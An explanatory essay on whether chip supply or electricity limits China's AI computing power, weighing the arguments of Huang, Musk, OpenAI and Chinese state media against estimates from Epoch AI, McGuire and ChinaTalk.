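# Whether chips or electricity is the binding constraint on China's AI computing power

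## What AI compute is made of, and what "binding constraint" means

AI compute is the total computing capacity of the specialised chips available for training and running AI models. Jensen Huang, head of the American chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the world's largest AI data centre, say that China's abundant electricity will let it overtake the United States in AI. Many analysts disagree, saying that China's compute depends on how many good chips it can make, buy or rent, and that spare electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

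### The parts of an AI chip

The AI chip that a data centre buys is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The processor die does the arithmetic. Next to it sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and feeds them to the processor. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, that carries thousands of very short copper wires between them. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has studied Huawei's chip plans, stacking fits more memory beside the processor, and the short wires move data far faster than a circuit board could.

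A single processor die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more speed put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies to eight stacks of HBM. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain defects and Huawei would have had to discard too many.

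Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the processor dies and does the advanced packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the HBM. Huawei also designs its own chips, but US controls have pushed it towards Chinese suppliers. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes processor dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is starting to make HBM, followed by a smaller firm, XMC. Packaging is less of a concern, since Chinese firms such as JCET have done it for decades. Only recently, though, has Huawei been able to source its Ascend chips entirely from Chinese suppliers. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and HBM from the two Korean firms, parts of a kind that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

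SMIC and CXMT in turn depend on tools that print circuit patterns, deposit and etch material, and inspect chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and SMIC has to work without them.

A shortage anywhere along this chain limits output of the finished product. A manufacturer with enough processor dies for ten thousand chips but enough HBM for six thousand can make only six thousand chips.

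The chips then go into servers with ordinary processors and other parts. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight Nvidia H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Cables and switches connect the servers inside a data centre, which needs a large supply of electricity. It also needs cooling, because practically all the electricity the machines use becomes heat. Analysts call the power that reaches the computing equipment IT power, which excludes cooling and other overhead.

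The heat makes it possible to estimate IT power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified the cooling towers and chillers at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, calculated how much heat they could remove, and estimated 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power across four buildings.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

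Chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in late 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 910C does not natively support that number format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. The 910C's is about 752 trillion operations per second and the H100's is 989 trillion, so one 910C counts as 0.76 H100e.

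| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4 |

Memory bandwidth, in the right-hand column, is how much data per second a chip can move between its memory and its processor. The H100e rating doesn't include it. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same H100e rating because they share a processor die, but the 950DT moves two and a half times as much data per second as the 950PR. Huawei appears to have fitted the 950PR with a cheaper, slower memory because HBM was scarce.

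Whether slow memory reduces performance depends on the task. When a model answers a question, the chip first processes the prompt, which is mostly arithmetic and suits the 950PR well. The chip then generates the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's weights for each piece, so a chip with slow memory is idle much of the time while data loads.

The H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, has the opposite profile, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts nearly 1.5 million H20s as about 224,000 H100 equivalents, but rates the H20 as arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

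The unit also leaves out networking. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. Nvidia joins 72 chips into a scale-up domain, a group with links so fast that it works almost as one machine. Each Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to chips inside the group but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei already joins 384 of its weaker chips in this way, though over slower links, and plans much larger groups.

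Software also affects speed, and can change it several times over on identical hardware. In one measurement that Epoch AI cites, the same type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip under one program for serving models and 9,228 under another. Nvidia's CUDA, the set of programs through which developers use its chips, has been refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, came more than a decade later, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Actual speed can also differ from rated speed on a simpler test. According to Blablová and Rahman, the Chinese lab DeepSeek got about 60% of an H100's performance out of the 910C, where the rating implies 76%.

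These omissions bias comparisons in different directions. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, but worse once software is counted. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes an index for inference (running finished models) that also counts memory and communication between chips. Its results can differ considerably from raw speed. For example, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most estimates of Chinese compute nonetheless use the H100e, which is good enough for gaps of ten or twenty times but a poor guide to gaps of 30%.

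### When a constraint binds

A binding constraint is the input that currently limits output, so that more of it raises output while more of the other inputs does not. For AI compute the relation fits on one line:

*usable compute = utilisation × performance per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip)*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in real work. Performance per chip can be measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The last term is the number of chips an operator can run, which is limited by both how many it has and how many it can power.

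A hypothetical site has 100 MW of IT power, and each chip needs 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and network. The site can power about 66,000 chips. If the operator can get only 40,000, they draw 60 MW and the other 40 MW sits unused. Doubling the power supply to 200 MW would not add any compute. Another 10,000 chips would raise the site's compute by a quarter, as would software that lifted utilisation from 40% to 50%. Power becomes the binding constraint only when the operator has more than about 66,000 chips, and any chips beyond that number can't be used without more power.

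The formula also gives some support to the electricity argument. When chips are the scarce input, power per chip does not affect total compute. If the 40,000 chips needed 2.5 kilowatts each instead of 1.5, they could all still run, and the operator would pay a bigger electricity bill for the same compute. When power is scarce, the formula reduces to utilisation × performance per watt × power available, so inefficient chips directly reduce total compute. A country with plenty of electricity can therefore use inefficient chips that would be impractical in a country short of power, but its electricity does not increase its supply of chips.

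Huawei's Horinger campus is a real site to compare with the invented one. Cottier and Bye estimate that three of its four buildings are running, with about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). If the buildings are alike, that is a little under 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C alone at 700 watts, so servers, network and spare margin presumably account for the rest. Dividing a site's power by the figure on a chip's data sheet therefore gives far too many chips.

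Horinger does not show whether chips or power is the scarce input, however. Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the site's power capacity, assuming that Huawei chips filled the racks, but a half-empty hall would have the same cooling towers on its roof. They checked that their estimate was plausible by comparing it with Huawei's sales, and it equals about 11% of the 910Cs sold in time to be installed there. This does not show that the racks are full.

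To count the "chips available", ChinaTalk adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought legally, chips smuggled into China, chips made by Chinese firms, and chips abroad that Chinese companies use over a network. China's own power supply doesn't limit the chips used from abroad, since those in a Malaysian data centre, for example, run on Malaysian electricity.

The number of AI chips China can make is in turn limited by whichever of processor dies, memory and packaging is in shortest supply. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as currently the binding constraint on Huawei's production. If Huawei paired more processing with each gigabyte of memory, it would need more silicon from SMIC, and SMIC's output might become the limit instead.

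Epoch AI also uses "constraint" in a looser sense when it writes that Huawei's constraint will start to shift by 2028 from HBM supply towards the performance of each chip. Performance per chip multiplies everything else in the formula, so improving it helps whichever input is scarce. Epoch AI expects more of Huawei's gap with Nvidia to come from weak chips and less from having too few of them.

### Three questions that get merged

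Public statements about chips and power often treat what limits China's compute, what limits America's, and what will decide the race between them as one question, though the answers can differ. Suppose one country has a million chips and enough power to run three million, while its rival has ten million of the same chips and enough power to run seven million. The first country is short of chips and runs only a million. The rival is short of power and leaves three million chips unused, but it still runs seven times as many as the first country. Electricity can therefore be the rival's bottleneck even if the first country is not about to overtake it. The first country would overtake it through power alone only if the rival's shortage became so severe that it could run fewer than a million chips.

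Some press articles move from what limits one country's AI computing power to who will win the AI race. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li Xuanmin, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, has a subtitle that calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave" and possibly one of the biggest deciding factors in the race. A barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, so the phrase describes a binding constraint, but on the United States rather than China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap. More power does that directly only if China has chips sitting idle for lack of electricity.

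A similar mistake arises with chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply performance per chip by the number of chips and find that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia this year. This figure compares two companies' output and leaves out electricity, so on its own it cannot show what is holding either country back. Compute also does not decide an AI race by itself, since one lab may get more out of the same chips than another.

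### What the United States controls

American export controls restrict China's supply of chips but not its electricity, which is why the dispute matters so much for policy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of finished AI chips to China, with limits on arithmetic speed and on the bandwidth between chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower links. Commerce barred those in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, though Washington has since changed its position on licences more than once. Controls on chipmaking tools have also grown since October 2022, "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule. HBM has been controlled since December 2024. The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access, the use of chips over a network,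 for example by renting them in another country. Its stated purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

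## The case that electricity will decide

On 5 November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." Speaking at an event in London, he complained of Western "cynicism" about AI and of new AI rules in American states, according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia’s Huang warns China will ‘win the AI race’* (2025). China, by contrast, was subsidising electricity for its data centres. "Power is free," he said, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China ‘Will Win’ the Global AI Race*. The subsidies in fact cut a data centre's energy bill by at most half, and only data centres with Chinese chips qualify. This helps Huawei in particular, because its chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work and the subsidies offset part of the extra cost.

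Nvidia then posted a softer statement on X, in which Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win by racing ahead and winning over developers worldwide. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, treats this as a retreat but thinks Huang's original forecast may be right if the race depends on who can build and power huge data centres rather than who has the better algorithms.

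People who put electricity first are making three different claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false:

- Power can make up for chip quality in China, because a country with plenty of electricity can run a larger number of weaker chips. Huang is the main advocate of this claim.
- Power limits the United States, where companies will soon own chips that they can't switch on. Huang, Musk, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Global Times all argue this.
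- Power sets the price of AI services, so the country with the cheapest electricity will win the customers. The economist Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, makes this case, and the Global Times makes part of it.

Musk adds a forecast of his own, that China will also solve its chip problem.

### How much electricity China has

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times the American total, Yew and Wen report. That is an average output of about 1,210 gigawatts (GW). In the same year, China added more than three times France's total generating capacity. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 adds 1,500 GW, more than the European Union has installed, with two-thirds of the growth from renewables. The energy plan that Beijing released in June 2026 is the first to make AI's demand for power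 part of national energy strategy, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026).

Data centres use a small share of China's electricity. Li writes in the Global Times that Chinese computing centres used about 170 billion kWh in 2025, or 1.6% of the national total, and cites official projections of around 800 billion kWh, or 6%, by 2030. American data centres used 192 billion kWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's reference case for 2030 is 649 billion kWh, or 11.8%.

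The planned capacity looks ample for the Chinese projection. Wind and solar plants produce much less than their rated output, but even if the new 1,500 GW averaged only a fifth of its rating, it would generate about 2.6 trillion kWh a year, four times the projected increase in data-centre demand. Factories, cars and air conditioners will use much of that, but Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW to spare in 2030, roughly three times what all the world's data centres will need by then. Morgan Stanley estimates that China will spend $560 billion on its grid in the five years to 2030, 45% more than in the previous five. Both forecasts appear in *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*, published by NAM, an American manufacturers' association.

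China's cheapest power is in the west. In Ningxia and Gansu it can cost as little as five cents per kWh, against 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). China is both sending electricity east and moving computing west. By July 2026 it had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service, Li reports, and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW. A national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" encourages companies to put energy-intensive training work beside western wind and solar farms.

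Hardly anyone in this debate denies that China could power many more AI chips than it has. They disagree about how much that helps.

### Huang's argument that energy makes up for chips

Huang made his fullest argument in April 2026 in *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview in which Patel raised a common objection. US controls keep EUV machines out of China, so Chinese factories are still at "7 nm," a manufacturing generation that TSMC's leading factories passed long ago. By some estimates, China therefore produces a tenth as much computing capacity as the United States. Patel thought this gap was valuable, and his example was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Because an American company developed such a model first, other American companies had time to patch their systems.

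Huang replied that AI is "a parallel computing problem." Many chips can share the work and calculate at the same time, so a builder with slow chips can use more of them. When energy is free, he asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together?" When Patel said that Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang answered, "They use twice as many."

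Using more chips takes more electricity, which China has in surplus. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," Huang said, and the reverse also holds. The United States is short of power, so Nvidia has to get as much work as it can from each watt. An operator with unlimited power can ignore efficiency and use old chips.

The figures in the previous section suggest that the power penalty would be small for China. At 0.76 H100e each, about 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs would provide a million H100e. If each needed 2 kilowatts, a little more than the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, they would draw about 2.6 GW. That is a lot for one site but only 0.2% of China's average generation. Ten million H100e would need about 2%. Huang is right on this point, and the inefficiency of Chinese chips is no reason to expect China to run out of electricity.

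He also thinks the chips are good enough. A 7 nm chip is "essentially Hopper," he said, meaning the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and most of the models in use at the time of the interview had been trained on Hopper chips. The 910C's ratings are not far below the H100's, which partly supports his view, but Nvidia has since moved on to much faster chips.

China also has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered," according to Huang, who compared them to the country's ghost cities. If he is right, a Chinese company could plug in a new shipment of chips at once, while an American company might wait years for a grid connection.

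Patel then asked whether China could make enough chips to fill them. Huang said Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips, "way more than Anthropic has." He added that China had plenty of processor dies and HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Patel objected that older memory might be nearly ten times slower than the newest, which would hold back both training and inference. Huang answered that "Huawei is a networking company" and could link its chips into one giant computer using silicon photonics, which carries data between them as light.

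In late August 2026 a reporter for the Chinese newspaper Global Times visited the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which Li describes as China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI cards. It had been running for more than a month and could reportedly meet 5 to 10% of China's domestic demand for tokens if used only for inference. So Chinese engineers can connect weaker, homegrown chips in very large numbers, though we can't tell from the number of cards how much compute they provide.

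Finally, Huang told Patel that transistors improve by about 25% a year and improved by perhaps 75% from Hopper to Blackwell, yet he counts Blackwell as 50 times better. Most of the gain therefore came from chip design, networking and algorithms. China can make progress on all three without EUV machines, and he says it has half the world's AI researchers. His argument is a fair answer to anyone who judges chips by nanometres alone. But the 50-fold gain was Nvidia's, and it came from engineers who designed the processors, links and software to work together. Huawei would have to achieve something similar with a younger software platform.

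### What Huang's argument would prove

In the same interview, Huang said that America has "100x more" compute "than anywhere else in the world." If he meant that literally, a tenfold increase in China's chips would give it only a tenth of American compute. He was probably exaggerating. Patel puts China's compute at a tenth of America's, in which case a tenfold increase would make the two equal, provided that the United States added nothing in the meantime.

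He said China already has enough computing power to pass the threshold for the capabilities that worry Americans, and that Mythos itself was trained on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing capacity. Patel rejected the idea of a threshold, because any extra compute lets a lab train a better model or run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. The two men would still disagree even if they accepted the same count of Chinese chips. If a threshold matters, electricity may already have let China reach it by making inefficient chips usable. But if each additional chip matters, it is still important how many chips China can obtain and how it compares with the United States.

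The argument also depends on there being four or ten times as many chips to join together. The empty data centres are awkward for Huang because powered buildings without chips are what one would expect if chips were the binding constraint. Patel made nearly the same point, suggesting that China had energy ready and needed to fill it with chips. Huang replied, "And they're good at manufacturing."

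That answer is the most important premise in his case, and it rests on his argument earlier in the interview that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years. His example was advanced packaging, once the great bottleneck at TSMC. The industry "swarmed" it, doubled capacity several times over, and people stopped talking about it. He said the same would happen with chipmaking machines given enough demand, because "once you can build one, you can build ten." But he was describing suppliers who can buy any tool they need, which SMIC can't. Later sections examine how far Chinese firms can expand without the best tools and how much abundant power can compensate for weaker chips.

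Chinese state media have taken up this idea. In *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*, published in China Daily, Zheng (2026) writes that Beijing is turning its lead in electricity into a "strategic counterweight" to American controls on advanced chips. This claim is looser than Huang's, because "counterweight" could mean that extra power replaces missing chips, or only that each country has an advantage the other lacks.

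### Musk and the chips that cannot be switched on

Musk reaches a bolder conclusion than Huang, for different reasons. In January 2026 he said on the *Moonshots* podcast that China will "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute" if current trends continue. *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026) reports him saying that China would then have more power than anyone else and "probably" more chips too.

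Musk argues that the output of AI chips is growing exponentially while the supply of usable electricity outside China is growing slowly, so at some point there will be more chips than that supply can run. In a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he predicted that this would happen by the third quarter of 2026. He counts transformers and cooling as part of the power supply, along with power stations, since a chip can't run without all of them. He repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that the world would soon make more chips than it could turn on, "except for China" (Asia Times, 2026). He also called China's growth in electricity "tremendous" there, according to Fortune (2026).

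Musk draws on his experience of building data centres. He told Cheeky Pint, another podcast, that people who estimate power needs from a chip's data sheet leave out the servers, the network, the cooling for the hottest hour of the year and the spare generators that run while others are being serviced. He estimates that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or about 3 kilowatts each.

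One of the *Moonshots* hosts, Dave Blundin, doubted that such valuable chips would sit idle. If they couldn't go into one huge training cluster, he said, their owners would scatter them around the world and use them for inference. Musk agreed that the chips would not stay off forever, but said his point was about how fast companies could turn them on. He also said that the limit could change over time, so one has to "pick a date" and ask what is scarce then. He expected electricity to be the limiting factor for at least two years, but warned that his own companies would "hit the chip wall" unless they built a chip factory.

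Musk's exception for China doesn't by itself show that China has abundant power, because a country can also switch on all its chips if it has few of them. Both may be true of China. His prediction of Chinese dominance also depends on China getting the chips it needs. He told *Moonshots* that China would "figure out the chips" because improvements at the leading edge bring diminishing returns. If each new generation of chips adds less than the one before, a country that is a generation or two behind is at less of a disadvantage.

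On Cheeky Pint, co-host John Collison asked Musk whether China's failure to replicate TSMC showed how hard chipmaking is. Musk said that China had failed to replicate ASML, which makes the lithography machines, and that this was "the limiting factor." He said China would be making vast numbers of chips if it had access to the most advanced processes. Even without that access, he expected it to make "pretty compelling chips in three or four years" (2029 or 2030). He thought China would "utterly dominate" unless the United States made breakthroughs, above all in robotics.

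Musk accepts that the controls on chipmaking tools work for now. His forecast holds only if power stays short in America until the end of the decade and Chinese chips improve a great deal by then. Without better chips, China's electricity won't be enough. He also overstates China's lead in electricity generation, though his argument works just as well with the actual figure. Liang and Chen, in *Tesla CEO reveals China's AI edge*, report his projection that China would generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States in 2026, and on Cheeky Pint he said it would pass three times. The ratio was 2.4 in 2025, so it would have to rise by a quarter in a single year to reach three.

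### The "electron gap"

OpenAI and Schmidt make a narrower case, which does not address Chinese chips and is compatible with China being desperately short of them. According to Yew and Wen, OpenAI warns that the United States "cannot maintain its AI advantage" if an "electron gap" with China persists, and complains of a "regulatory chokehold" on new power plants. Schmidt told Congress in 2025 that America needed "energy in all forms," renewable or not, and quickly. Both were urging Washington to let companies build faster.

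Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Fortune that China has "basically" unlimited cheap energy, while the United States has a "massive energy bottleneck."

In the Global Times, Li grants that the United States leads in high-end chips and frontier models, but argues that shortages of power and grid capacity keep it from fully using them. According to the article, a country needs enough electricity over the year and must also deliver it where and when it is needed, at a voltage steady enough for the chips, because small swings can cause errors or knock equipment offline. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, credits China's unified grid, long-distance lines and renewable bases with providing such a supply. American companies increasingly build private power plants beside their data centres instead, and each plant secures power for one site.

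Huang offers the best reason to expect the American power shortage to last. He told Patel that adding chip capacity is "a 2-3 year problem," but that energy takes longer and no country can build a new industry without it. If he is right, power will become the scarcer input because it is slower to expand, and a country that built ahead of demand will have an advantage that others can't quickly buy.

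### If AI becomes a commodity

Xie, who works in Shanghai, argues that the AI contest will depend more on the output and price of electricity than on who has the most compute. He says good AI models have turned out to be fairly easy to make. Chinese companies keep releasing open ones, and in his view the latest from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have closed the perceived gap with American models. As more arrive, he expects models to become a commodity like steel or aluminium, which customers will buy on price, and he identifies electricity as the main cost of providing the service.

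He thinks China is well placed to win it. The levelised cost of its solar power, which spreads the cost of a plant over all the electricity it generates, fell to about two US cents per kWh in 2025. Carrying that electricity to the eastern industrial belt can easily double the cost, so it makes sense to put data centres next to the solar farms. China opened its first large project of this kind in May 2026 in Zhongwei, Ningxia. It supplies data centres directly with 500 MW of solar power, with 1.5 GW of wind power to follow.

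A column in the Taipei Times (2025) predicted that electricity, rather than algorithms or chips, would decide the next stage of the AI race, because China treats AI as public infrastructure and can spread open models widely at low cost. Li describes companies investing on the same premise in Inner Mongolia, where the cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab signed 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion) in late August 2026. The projects include data centres and "token factories" next to cheap renewable power, and are meant to make inference cheaper and sell Chinese models abroad.

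The weak point in this case is the claim that electricity is the main cost. When Patel and Collison interviewed Musk for Cheeky Pint, Patel put electricity at only 10 to 15% of the total cost of owning a data centre, with most of the rest going on chips. Musk did not dispute the share and said that the problem was getting the power at all. If Patel is right, halving the price of electricity would save an operator 5 to 7.5% of that total, and free electricity would save at most 15%. An operator whose chips needed twice as much power for the same work would save nothing from half-price electricity.

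Xie would have a stronger argument from running costs. A company that has already paid for its chips will keep selling tokens at any price that covers the cost of running them, and much of that cost is electricity. If many companies have idle chips, competition will push prices down towards that level, and cheap power will be a large advantage. But while chips are scarce, customers bid against each other to use them, prices stay well above the cost of electricity, and the owners of the chips keep the difference. China could then offer the world's cheapest tokens but have too few chips to supply very many.

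### What the speakers stand to gain

Almost everyone who makes these arguments would benefit if governments believed them. Huang wants to sell chips in China and has repeatedly asked Washington to relax its restrictions, according to Business Recorder. He also gains from new American power plants, since his customers need electricity to run his chips. Musk's companies sell batteries and solar equipment and aim to make 100 GW of solar cells a year. They also plan to put data centres in orbit, and a shortage of electricity on Earth would be the main reason for customers to use them. OpenAI wants faster permits for the power its data centres need, and Schmidt invests in technology companies that would benefit too. The Global Times and China Daily belong to a party-state that would like Americans to think export controls are futile. Xie, an independent economist and consultant on global economics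 and financial markets, has no obvious stake in the answer.

The speakers' interests don't refute their claims. AI work runs in parallel regardless of Huang's interest in selling chips, and China's generating figures are the same whoever quotes them. Businesspeople with a stake in the outcome may also know more than their critics, as Musk plainly does about the difficulty of powering a large data centre. A speaker's interest matters more when we have only their word for a claim, as with the "millions" of Huawei chips and the empty data centres.

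Huang's interest in selling chips to China may also explain why he makes the country sound both very strong and far behind in the same conversation. If China already has plenty of chips, restricting Nvidia's sales achieves nothing, and if the United States has a hundred times more compute, selling to China does little harm. But if the American lead is that large, China's electricity has done little to close it.

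## The case that chip supply decides

Analysts who see chips as the binding constraint mostly accept the previous section's electricity figures. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, data, research talent, algorithms and applications. He thinks the United States leads in AI only because of its access to advanced computing power. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and worked on technology at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, so he is partly judging the work of a government he served in.

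In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but he thought it mattered more that the United States would still own far more AI chips, and better ones. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and a frontier model might take millions by 2030.

### Two gaps that multiply

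The AI compute a country produces in a year is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. China is behind on both, so its gap in total compute is larger than its gap in either one. Electricity is not part of this calculation, and China already has enough to run all the chips it makes.

Epoch AI estimated both terms for 2026, using Huawei for China and Nvidia for the United States:

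| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100e | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the performance, so the total computing power of its chips is under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%. Doubling China's electricity supply would not change any number in the table.

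The H100e total already includes the computing power of Huawei's multi-chip systems, although some people object that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strength in selling whole systems. One ChinaTalk reader pointed to the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and delivers about 300 petaflops (300 million billion operations per second) at 16 bits, roughly what 384 separate chips add up to. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire said that he and his government colleagues had always assumed Huawei could link its chips without any loss, and that what matters is how many systems it can build. Even on very generous assumptions about chip production, he expects Huawei to build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger SuperPods by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

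### The hundredfold argument

McGuire also compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's in a scenario generous to Huawei. Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025, increases production by half each year, and moves to a better chip each year. Because Huawei's chips barely improve, the total computing power of its output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Huawei makes half as many chips, which McGuire considers more realistic, the figure falls to 1% by 2027.

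He then argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. Starting from 800,000 chips, that increase would bring Huawei to 80 million. If four million chips would give it 2% of Nvidia's output, 80 million would give it about 40%. A lower starting point would make the share smaller. In the interview, he had estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million Ascends in 2027 to match Nvidia, assuming for simplicity that both companies made only their best chip.

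This calculation estimates only the size of the gap. The next section covers why Huawei can't expand faster, which depends on memory, factories and tools. The estimate assumes Nvidia keeps to its published plans. Epoch AI notes reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028, so McGuire's estimate of the 2027 gap may be somewhat too large.

McGuire's forecast has held up better than the official figure he defended. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that the government probably had good reason for its number. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000, four times as many and the same number McGuire had called an aggressive assumption. Huawei's share for 2026 still comes out near the 4% he predicted in that scenario. With a gap of 25 times, even a very large error about Huawei's production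 would not close it.

Epoch AI expects the share to be around 1% in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### How much compute China has in all

One company's yearly output is only part of what Chinese firms can use. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk put the whole stock at 2.8 million H100e:

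| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come largely from company reports and sales data. Those for smuggling and renting come mainly from simulations that draw each uncertain input at random, many thousands of times, and record the spread of results. These simulated estimates are fragile. News of one alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

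Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk instead used the amount of work China's chips do to estimate how many it has bought. He calculated that Chinese AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Assuming that 55% of the chips deployed for inference are working at any moment, the services need about 431,000. Training takes another 128,000, bringing the total to roughly 558,000. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, since others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. That implies a total of 2.8 million H100e, which matches the count of chips, although the two researchers had not compared results beforehand.

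The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the last step divides by a guessed 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. Guesses between 10% and 30% would give answers between 5.6 million and 1.9 million. This step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. The compute in use averages about 270,000 H100e, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

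A ChinaTalk reader found a discrepancy in the opposite direction. China reports processing 140 trillion tokens a day, which would take 7.3 million H100e at the rate Corvino used for business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. Well-tuned servers can process tokens more than ten times as fast, so the discrepancy is poor evidence that China has a much larger stock of chips, but it does show that the demand estimate is unreliable.

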